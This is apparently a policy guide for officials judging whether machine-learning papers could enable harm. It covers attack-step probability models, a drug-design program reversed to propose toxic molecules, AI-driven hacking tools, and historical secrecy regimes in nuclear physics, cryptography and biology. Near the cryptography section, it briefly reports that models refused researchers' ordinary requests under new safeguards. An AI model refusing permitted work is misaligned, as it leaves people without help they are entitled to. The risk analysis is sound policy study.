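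Another approach uses search only on games, then trains a language model on the records. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained programs to play board games with tree search, then turned the records into text explaining which move the program chose, which alternatives it considered and what would have followed. Training a small language model on this text raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6, although the text contained no mathematics lessons. The gain varied with the language model. The method also needed exact game rules, because the researchers replayed every line of play and discarded records that did not match.

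Tree search can work on text when a program can check the answers, so a reviewer who read DeepSeek's paper in January 2025 and wrote "tree search does not work on language" would need to correct the file. The case for using tree search on essays, persuasion or strategy remains much weaker.

### Diffusion, from images to text

Many image generators use a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to pictures and a model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Text needs a different kind of damage because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's color can. Most diffusion language models therefore learn to fill in hidden tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. To write, such a model starts with every token hidden and can fill in several at once, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token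 at a time.

Diffusion language models are attractive because they can produce text quickly. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites open-weight diffusion models that are about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary models of similar accuracy, and commercial systems from 2025 reported to be up to 10 times as fast. But a widely cited 2025 study had found that a diffusion model needed about 16 times as much training computation as an ordinary model to predict text equally well.

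Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check that figure. With the older design and scoring they got 17.8, close to the original result. They then changed the scoring and the design:

| Version of the diffusion model | Training computation compared with an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Older design and scoring | 17.8 times |
| Same models, scored in the order in which they would really write | 12.8 times |
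| New design, writing in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| New design, blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| New design, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

More than a quarter of the original gap came from how researchers had measured it. Much of the rest disappeared as the method became more like the competing one. A model that writes in blocks works through a text in order, like an ordinary model, and fills in blanks only within each block. Models with smaller blocks take less compute to train but can produce fewer tokens at once, so they lose some of the speed advantage.

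Diffusion worked on text while it still looked too expensive to train at scale, so an official would answer "does it work on language?" differently from "is it worth using?" If the ratio for blocks of 32 also held for larger models, the $21,000 training run in the previous section would cost about $164,000. That is a big assumption, since the comparison used runs about a hundredth of that size. Someone who downloads finished weights gets the speed without paying for the training.

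### Signs that a method may transfer

A reviewer can usually tell from the description of the experiments whether a method needs a simulator. The next step is to work out what the simulator provides. In the 2017 work on preferences, it gave the agent somewhere to practise, but a language model does not need a simulator for that because it can practise by writing. In board games, the simulator also provides exact rules and a definite result for every line of play, which ordinary text lacks. A method that depends on those features is likely to work first on mathematics and code, or to need substantial changes.

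It also helps to know whether a program or a person judges if an attempt succeeded. If a program can do it, researchers can run millions of attempts cheaply, and the obvious uses on text are tasks where a program can also check the answer. If people have to judge, the method may cover a much wider range of writing, but someone has to pay them and keep their standards consistent. The simulated robots needed about 700 human comparisons per task, and good summaries needed tens of thousands, which is a lot for a student to collect but not for a company. A method that has to score unfinished work deserves more doubt, because DeepSeek's tree search had difficulty doing this.

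The most direct evidence is an attempt to use the method on text. An official can look for one in a few minutes by searching for the method's name together with "language model", or by looking through later papers that cite it. A convincing success shows that the method works on language, at least for the kind of text tested. A failure is weaker evidence because it may come from a small model or one faulty part, as with the branch-choosing rule in tree search. Researchers who report failures often put them near the end of a paper, and DeepSeek's are in an appendix headed "Unsuccessful Attempts". Finding no attempt is weaker still when the method is new, because attempts on text may come years later. The first results with GPT-2 came more than two years after the paper on robots and Atari.

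These signs come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are already known, so a reviewer cannot use them to calculate how likely a method is to work on text. Methods that nobody managed to move to text are also underrepresented, because researchers seldom devote a paper to a failure. If the signs conflict, a reviewer could usefully ask an expert, "What would you use as the score if you tried this on text?" An expert who has a ready answer can probably also say who is working on adapting the method.

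### Harm that does not involve language

A method that fails on text can still be dangerous. Better vision could help a drone find a target, face recognition can help a government track its critics, and researchers have used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. Knowing whether a method works on language helps a reviewer judge how widely it might spread, but failure on language is a poor reason to clear a paper on any of these subjects.

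Success on language also doesn't mean that a method will help with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and varied how much reasoning a model did before answering. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

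Mistakes in visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects, made up 73% of all wrong answers. The human volunteers did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. But another test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), found similar weaknesses with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

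The gap may not last. On the same strict measure, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision and 98.3% on mathematical tasks. Even so, an official worried about drones should look for experiments on aerial images or video, because a large gain in mathematical reasoning is weak evidence that a model can pick out a half-hidden vehicle.

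## Could the method become a working part of a harmful system?

A vision method that helps a drone find its target is only one part of a weapon. Someone still has to supply the aircraft, the explosive and a way past the defences. Most machine-learning methods can do harm only as part of a larger system like this. To assess a method, a reviewer needs to know what else the system requires and whether the lack of such a method was the main thing stopping people from building it.

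### Splitting a harmful project into steps

Suppose criminals want to extort money from a company by encrypting its files. They have to find a company with a weakness, break into its network, spread to the important computers before anyone notices, and collect the payment. Let the chances of success at these steps be 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which are invented numbers. If success at one step does not affect the chances at the others, the chance that the whole attack works is their product:

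0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.036

About 36 attempts in 1,000 succeed, mainly because breaking in is hard. A method that raised the chance of breaking in from 0.1 to 0.4 would quadruple the number of successes to 144 in 1,000. A method that raised the chance of finding a target from 0.9 to 0.99 would increase it by only a tenth, to about 40 in 1,000. Even a perfect target-finding method could not exceed 40 in 1,000 while the other steps stayed the same, though it might be the more impressive piece of research.

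Security researchers call the hardest steps in an attack bottlenecks. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for bottlenecks in seven common kinds of cyberattack, which they chose partly by using records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks. They divided an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to stealing or destroying something, and asked experts how much effort each stage had taken in past cases. They argue that the main danger of AI here is that it could make the most demanding stages easy. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take an expert months.

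They then gave a Google model of the time 50 challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mostly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Models have since improved so much that the score is only of historical interest, but the approach still works.

A reviewer can make a rough list of steps without knowing any machine learning. The best person to ask for help may be someone who knows the crime, such as a fraud investigator, because an expert on the method may not know which part of a fraud is difficult.

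### When the steps affect one another

The multiplication above assumes that the steps are independent, and often they are not. Attackers skilled enough to break in are probably also better than most at spreading unnoticed. If half of all attackers could spread through a network, but 90% of those who break in can, the right number for that step is 0.9 and the total is 0.065. But if break-ins are clumsy and usually alert the company, so that only 20% of intruders manage to spread, the total falls to 0.014.

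Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the correct overall chance of a successful attack, even if the steps are linked, as long as each chance is estimated only for the attempts that reach that step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) does this for an attack that starts with a deceptive email. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do it for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Predicting the effect of an improvement to one step is harder. For example, a tool that lets unskilled people break in also brings in attackers who are bad at spreading through a network, so four times as many break-ins would lead to fewer than four times as many successful attacks.

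A method can also give attackers a second way to do a step. Suppose two unrelated ways of breaking in each work 10% of the time, and an attacker can try both. The chance that at least one works is

0.1 + 0.1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.19

where the subtraction stops the cases in which both work from counting twice. The total nearly doubles, although the new way is no better than the old one. A reviewer who only asked whether the method beats existing tools would miss this.

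The product is also the chance of success for only one attempt. To estimate the harm over a year, Murray and colleagues multiply it by the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, and the damage from each success. A gang that makes 100 attempts a year with a 3.6% chance of success can expect three or four successes. If a new component means each attempt takes less time or money, and the gang can now make 1,000 a year, it can expect 36 successes with the same chance of success per attempt. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a method saves attackers time or money, as well as whether it makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

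None of this produces numbers that an official could safely act on. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part gave very different estimates of how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. One seems to have ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it. The researchers advise against using their exact results for decisions. The exercise can still give a non-specialist a rough idea of which step is hardest and whether the method helps with it. Steps that already usually succeed can mostly be skipped. To save their experts' time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about any step with at least an 85% chance of success, since perfecting such a step could raise the total by at most 18%.

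### Measuring the marginal contribution

In the extortion example, a method that breaks in 40% of the time quadruples the total only if the best tool attackers have today works 10% of the time. If they can already buy one that works 35% of the time, the total rises from 0.126 to 0.144, an increase of one seventh. The method's marginal contribution depends on what attackers already have, but the result reported in the paper would be the same in both cases.

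Any estimate depends on the baseline, the existing situation that the reviewer chooses for comparison. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies increasingly rely on such comparisons but make them inconsistently. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets its baseline using incident reports and records of how often an attack happened before attackers had language models. Officials can often find similar material in the annual reports of police forces and security agencies.

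The reviewer can compare tools, skills and materials separately. For tools, the reviewer asks what already does the job and at what price. For skills, the reviewer asks who could already do the step and who could do it with the method. Materials matter because a method may produce excellent plans that nobody can carry out without equipment that is hard to buy.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, included a grid of skills and materials in the *Appendix* to its advice on AI models with public weights. The columns show who could make a weapon with a model's help, from people with a specialised doctorate to the average adult. The rows show where they could get the materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local shop. NTIA suggests doing nothing if making the weapon takes a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier,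 but restricting the model, the materials or both if a hobbyist could make it with materials from a shop. It offers the grid only as an illustration and wants subject experts to maintain any real one.

A reviewer could use the same grid to compare the situation before and after a paper appears. If the method moves a project from the doctorate column to the hobbyist column, its contribution is large, even if the best chemists could already do the project without it. Helping only people with doctorates work faster probably matters less, unless there are many of them or they work for a hostile government.

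Some attackers won't be able to use the method because they lack the skill or can't afford to run it. If a fifth of attackers can use a method that raises their chance of breaking in from 0.1 to 0.4, the average chance across all attackers rises only to 0.16.

An estimate of marginal contribution needs a date, just as an estimate of cost does. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), which assesses AI's contribution to each of seven steps in an attack, left out the search for weaknesses in encryption because AI could not yet do it. Nineteen months later, AI agents at Google DeepMind were helping to make old 1,024-bit keys cheaper to attack.

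### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence about one harmful use of one AI system into whether the system can do it at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether people really use it that way (observed use). The framework applies to finished systems, so a reviewer with only a paper has to look for systems that use the method, or imagine one.

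Showing that a harmful use is plausible usually requires experts to try to make the system do something harmful, which is known as red-teaming. One success at the harmful task is enough, and success at a similar task may be too. Failure is much weaker evidence, because someone else might find a better way to ask. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which researchers got better answers from a model by first telling it to take a deep breath.

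Performance means quality, reliability, cost and ease of use compared with the alternatives. For some harms, researchers can measure these directly. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which researchers, posing as constituents, sent 7,132 American state legislators letters written by people or by a language model. The legislators answered the model-written letters only slightly less often than the others, so someone could plausibly use a model to fake public opinion.

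Studies can easily leave out the comparison with existing tools. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and the resulting preprint got a lot of attention from politicians and the press. But the researchers had not checked whether the students could have learned as much from a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry write that later studies that made such comparisons "led to a messier picture of the threat".

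Evidence of observed use shows who misuses a system, for what purpose and how often. It comes from companies that monitor their users, journalists and other investigators, and incident databases. Officials who use this evidence don't have to guess what criminals might want, but they won't see any misuse that criminals manage to hide.

| Stage | Evidence needed | What a non-specialist can do |
|---|---|---|
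| Plausibility | Expert attempts to produce the harm, or something close to it | Look for published attempts, but leave the testing to experts |
| Performance | Quality, reliability and cost, compared with existing tools or people | Check that there was a comparison and what it was with, but leave the quality of the study to experts |
| Observed use | Reports of real misuse, with the actor, purpose and frequency | Read official warnings and ask police or a security agency |

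Non-specialists are best able to assess evidence of observed use. But a newly published paper has no record of misuse, and by the time one exists, the harm has begun. For new methods, officials have to rely mainly on evidence of plausibility and performance, and experts do most of that assessment. A reviewer who can't judge an experiment can still notice that it has no comparison group.

The framework also covers only the harmful uses that somebody thinks of. To find them, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts in different fields and studying how similar technologies have been misused. The inventors of a method may not be much help, as a drug company found in 2021.

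### A drug-design program with its goal reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, had a program that proposed new molecules and used other models to predict their effects. The program normally gave lower scores to molecules that were likely to be toxic. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how people could misuse such technology. To prepare, the company's researchers changed the scoring so that the program looked for toxic molecules instead.

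The program took less than six hours on the company's own server to propose 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical weapons that were absent from the training data, as well as new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic. The researchers published the result in 2022 as a warning and left out the details of their method. Ekins, the company's chief executive, recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. His account appears in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides that reproduces part of the article.

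The study covered only the design of the molecules. The researchers did not make any of them, test whether they were toxic, check how hard they would be to produce, or study how someone could use them as a weapon. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from this year, concludes that the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not that the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the study made the design step plausible but left its performance largely unmeasured.

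Design was probably never the bottleneck. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) replied that the world already has more than enough chemical weapons. Someone who wants one can start from a known agent, but must still obtain the ingredients, make it without dying and deliver it. If those steps stop almost everyone, thousands of new designs add little. The best counterargument is that governments control chemicals partly by listing them, and they cannot list a molecule nobody has seen. An unlisted molecule would be more useful to a government with good laboratories than to an amateur.

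An official reading the company's earlier papers would have found a tool for making safer drugs. The dangerous version used essentially the same method with a different goal. Asking the researchers might not have helped. Although they had worked on nerve poisons and Ebola, they wrote of possible misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". A reviewer can ask more specifically what the program would produce if someone rewarded the result it now avoids.

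### What matters in a biological design tool

Similar programs can predict how proteins behave or propose new proteins. Researchers call them biological design tools and use them to develop vaccines, antibodies and antivenoms. In the last two years, several groups have tried to identify which of these tools deserve closer scrutiny.

The size of the training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 FLOP, an amount of computation that would cost roughly $210,000 at the rental price used earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, written for the American engineering-biology organisation EBRC, Rivera (2025) objects to such thresholds because a specialised model can be very capable with little computation.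 Rivera prefers thresholds based on what a tool can do, although these require good tests and a clear description of the threat.

A tool's capabilities are also a better guide to its danger than the diseases it covers. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues advised governments against building their tests around lists of dangerous pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, but they go out of date and can make officials feel safer than they are. Pannu and colleagues would first test for abilities that could help someone create a disease that spreads, because a pandemic can grow on its own while a poison harms only the people it reaches. By that standard, the drug company's program would not be among the first tools tested.

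A third consideration is how much laboratory work a tool saves. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, published this year, explains that these models increasingly replace trial and error with predictions. At a workshop in January 2025, developers of protein-design tools argued that a design on a computer is not dangerous in itself, and that people have to make and test many designs to find one that works. Rivera accepts this for current tools but expects less testing to be needed as predictions improve. Reviewers can often track this change through the share of tested designs that worked, which papers report. If that share rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten, users can expect to do about a hundredth of the testing.

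Officials can use the same reasoning to find places to intervene. People who want to make a designed protein usually order custom DNA from a company, and Rivera recommends that these companies screen every order for dangerous sequences. Officials can therefore make a project harder at this step even if they can do nothing about the design tool. Rivera does not want to rely on screening alone, partly because AI can design sequences that look nothing like the known dangerous ones.

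Experts still disagree about how much these tools add, and an official in 2025 could have found very few measurements of it. Developers tend to call the risks small and poorly defined, while some biosecurity experts want to restrict the tools and their training data. Pannu and colleagues found no published independent assessment of the security risks of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. They also gave examples of worrying abilities for each known category of dangerous research, but scientists had fully achieved and confirmed only one of those abilities.

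### Open models as parts of hacking systems

The evidence for cyberattacks is much better, because people are already carrying them out. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use automated hacking software that security teams developed to test their own defences. They combine it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. The language model selects the next step, and the rest of the software provides the tools to carry it out.

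Here a language model is a working part of a harmful system. According to Martin, one of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them "no new capability", but it also described "an uplift in capability". These findings are consistent because the gain is in speed, persistence and cost. The software works faster and searches more thoroughly than human attackers who lack these tools, and it costs little to run against many targets. In the extortion example, the main effect would be more attempts. A thorough search also makes a break-in more likely at a company that forgot to fix one weakness.

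The attack software generates a lot of activity, so defenders can easily detect it, although future versions may generate less. The NCSC also thinks that good standard security would have prevented nearly every attack it has seen.

The warning is about complete models, but an official has to assess a single paper. Each model depends on a great many published methods, so nobody can trace the attacks back to one paper and say that they would not have happened without it.

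### When almost any method could be a component

The main objection to this question is that almost any general method could become a component of something harmful, so a reviewer who asks only whether it could will flag nearly everything. For example, a better way of adjusting a model's weights during training will improve both a translation program and a hacking program. Asking whether someone could copy a method into another domain has the same weakness.

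The usual test is how much the method would contribute to the harm. Fraudsters use spreadsheets, but a better spreadsheet would hardly increase fraud, because difficulty with bookkeeping isn't what stops people from committing it. A method deserves attention if it makes a hard step much easier and attackers have no good substitute. A method for removing a chatbot's safety training could qualify, unless attackers can already download an equally capable model that never had safety training.

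This works for methods with a particular use but fails for methods that improve all models a little. If a slightly better language model raised the chance of success at every step of the extortion attack by a tenth, the chances would become 0.99, 0.11, 0.55 and 0.88. The overall chance of success, which is their product, would rise by 46% to 0.053, but a reviewer checking one step at a time would find nothing remarkable.

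Small gains also add up across papers. If each of 14 methods cuts the cost of training by 5%, together they cut it by about half. Training costs have halved about every eight months, as discussed earlier, because of many improvements, plenty of which would look negligible on their own. An official who judged each paper by its marginal contribution could approve every one, even if together they made hacking software much more capable.

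The choice of baseline can hide this growth. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if developers compare each new model only with existing ones, the total risk could grow exponentially. If every release adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the tenth carries about 2.6 times the original risk, even though no single increase seems alarming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a stricter comparison that European transport regulators use. A new system must introduce no more risk than the best existing ones, so small increases cannot accumulate.

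An official could instead compare each new method with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025. That would show the accumulated growth, but after a few years nearly every method would look dangerous, including those that add nothing to what anyone can already download. A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether the country needs stronger defences, but the current baseline is better for deciding whether to restrict one paper, because a restriction can only take away what that paper adds.

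If a method improves everything slightly, neither baseline gives a good reason to single out the paper. The harm depends on which models developers build with the method and who gets to use them. Tests on finished models can measure that harm far better than an official can by reading about a training procedure. The reviewer can record the paper as a general improvement and note how large a gain it reports, so that whoever tests the next models knows what may have changed.

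## How have governments judged dangerous research in other fields?

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists have all had to decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish, and governments have tried several ways of making that decision for them. These cases are the best available evidence of how well an official can expect to judge the dangers of a machine-learning paper.

### Nuclear physics

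In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms can split, which releases energy. In *We've Been Here Before*, a history of earlier attempts to manage new technologies, Aidinoff and Kaiser write that within a year scientists in at least five countries had realized that splitting uranium might be used to make a weapon. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, asked his colleagues in spring 1939 to stop publishing on the subject. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries. Szilard then suggested that they send papers to journals as usual, to record who had been first, and that editors hold back the dangerous ones until it was safe to print them.

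Nobody could enforce this plan, but some journals followed it, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of the same history. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee, and American editors could send it papers they had doubts about. So physicists judged the papers by asking whether a result had military value.

One result that physicists withheld was about carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows down neutrons, the particles that split uranium, without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and found that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would probably work. Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in early 1941, probably with impure graphite, and got a figure that was much too high.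 The German project kept relying on heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway. Historians disagree about how much difference withholding the result made, since German officials also worried about the cost of purifying graphite. But the case remains one of the best arguments for withholding a paper, because readers could have learned from a single number which material to buy.

Withholding papers also gave information away. Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues in the Soviet Union noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. They took this as confirmation that a weapon was possible and pressed Soviet officials harder to take it seriously. People who follow a field can see when a whole subject disappears from its journals, though they are unlikely to notice the absence of a single paper.

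After the war, Congress replaced the voluntary system with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret". Such information was secret from the moment someone produced it until the new Atomic Energy Commission reviewed and released it. An official applying this rule needs to know only what a document is about, not estimate how much harm it could do.

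In 1945, officials used a more discriminating test to decide what the Army could publish about the bomb project. They could release a fact if competent scientists already knew it or could guess it, or if about 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Officials were close to asking how much publication would add to what other scientists knew or could soon discover, and a reviewer today could ask an expert the same question about a learning method.

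The secrecy did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Aidinoff and Kaiser suggest that excessive secrecy may even have sped up the arms race, though nobody knows how fast it would have gone otherwise. They have better evidence that the rules cut off legitimate research and discouraged private investment in the United States. Officials also used the rules against their critics, whose lawyers often could not see the relevant information. Controls on materials probably did more than secrecy to slow the spread of weapons, because making enriched uranium or plutonium takes large plants that are hard to hide.

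### Cryptography from the 1970s

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on making and breaking codes, in secret. In 1976 and 1977, university researchers published the first public-key systems, including RSA. In these systems, anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, but only the holder of the matching private number can read it. An NSA employee soon warned the main engineering society, without mentioning his employer, that presenting such work at international meetings could break arms export law.

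Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who never took government money. An order lasts a year, but officials can keep renewing it, and thousands are in force.

In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on another group's voice scrambler. It withdrew both that year after protests. In 1987 it imposed one on a method of proving identity that three Israeli researchers had already described at conferences, and soon had to withdraw it. Patent officials see only inventions that somebody wants to patent, and a secrecy order does little good once the inventor has published. Machine-learning researchers often post their papers online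 as soon as they finish them, so such orders would miss most of their work.

The NSA wanted to see papers before publication. A group of academics and officials, convened by the American Council on Education, considered giving the agency legal power to require this, but in 1981 recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the agency, which would ask for changes if it thought publication would harm national security. An author who disagreed could appeal to a small advisory committee and was free to publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and called such controls unnecessary.

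The agency objected to few of the papers it received. Its judgement is hard to assess from this record, because authors who expected an objection did not have to submit anything and outsiders could not examine the agency's reasons. A paper could also become public after an objection had succeeded. In 1989 Xerox sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's cryptographers, on new ways of encrypting data. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

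Secrecy can also make little difference even when it succeeds, because outsiders may soon make the same discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974 but kept them within the intelligence world. American academics found the same ideas independently within about three years. The American government then tried to control the export of encryption software in the 1990s, but lost that fight, partly in court.

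### The NSA and AI-assisted code-breaking

The NSA is now considering much stronger controls than it obtained in 1981. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people familiar with the proposals. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The proposals would also make it harder for commercial users to use AI to search for weaknesses in codes, and would give the NSA the first look at any significant finding.

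The same two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-assisted cryptography research at the agency's request. Google's work reportedly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

On December 8 the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was protecting the companies from spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and staff (The Straits Times, 2026, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies*). But the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), so its statement is compatible with most of what Reuters reported.

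The companies' public statements are easier to rely on. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had told the government about the weaknesses they had found and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

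Three days later, Anthropic announced new limits for all its customers. *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, an essay by the academic cryptographer Grubbs (2026), quotes Anthropic's new ban on using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that they may block some harmless work in number theory and the theory of computation. The affected sessions could still be a large share of those that cryptographers need.

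The agency has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Encryption protects banking, private messages and government communications, so a new attack could do damage before anyone has time to replace the weak systems. VandeHei reported a fear of Chinese theft, which is part of the same concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

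The secret may also need to last only a few years. Engineers have already designed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, to resist quantum computers. The two companies say the new weaknesses do not affect the official American standards for it, and both plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, an attack on the old systems will be much less useful, though spies could still use it to read encrypted messages they had stored earlier. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting such material.

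Critics reply that the United States cannot stop other countries from discovering the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would simply do the research that American ones could not. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI lend this some support. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for code-breaking, which nobody has shown publicly, the pause has already used up most of the lead.

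The MIT cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, distinguishes caution about disclosing findings from slowing down discovery. She welcomes coordination with security agencies over findings that threaten systems in use, but argues that people can trust a code only after many others have tried to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers would probably agree with her on this.

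Castro, who writes for a technology-policy think tank, doubts that the government protects encryption well. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken encryption, including by influencing an official standard for generating keys. An agency that also breaks codes has a reason to hide and exploit any weakness it finds first.

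Grubbs worries more about everyone outside the large companies. He expects firms such as Google to negotiate exceptions, leaving small companies and independent researchers with weaker tools. He also says that engineers replacing vulnerable systems need AI to understand the attacks. One of the Reuters sources added that foreign cryptographers' own work could be classified and they could be barred from seeing it. Grubbs says the restrictions could stifle academic research. It is too early to know whether they will, but he says models have already refused colleagues' ordinary requests.

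On the public evidence, the government has a stronger case for delaying publication of a known attack than for pausing the search for new ones. Delay gives people time to replace a system that researchers know is weak. A pause protects against theft but leaves undiscovered weaknesses for somebody else to find. Officials may have secret evidence that changes this conclusion, but outsiders could not then check their judgement, just as they could not in the 1980s.

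### Biology

Biologists also began with a voluntary pause. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California proposed safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. In 1976 the US government turned these into rules for the projects it funded.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then made its own decision. Its review board, which drew on people from outside the laboratories, met twice a week through the autumn of 1976. The board heard scientists explain their experiments and held public debates between supporters of different safety rules. It asked for stricter rules than the federal government had, including regular inspections, and the city council approved them unanimously in February 1977. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit these clear rules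 with helping Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology, although having Harvard and MIT in the city must have helped as well.

This is an encouraging example for non-specialist officials, but the board had months to learn and was mainly judging the risk of accidents. After the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, officials worried more about deliberate misuse. In 2007 a federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, set out seven effects that should make people look more closely at an experiment:

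- making a disease agent or toxin more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine without a good medical or agricultural reason
- helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a population more vulnerable to it
- creating a new agent or bringing back an extinct one.

A 2012 policy for government-funded research combined these effects with a list of 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus and dangerous strains of bird flu. If a project used something on the list and might produce one of the effects, the researcher's institution had to assess whether others could directly misuse the results. If they could, the institution had to agree on precautions with the funding agency. A non-specialist can do much of the initial check for a listed agent and one of the effects, because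 a paper's summary usually names both, but experts have to do the rest.

The hardest test of this approach came just before the policy was published. H5N1 bird flu rarely spreads between people, but Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Both groups submitted papers to leading journals. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments.

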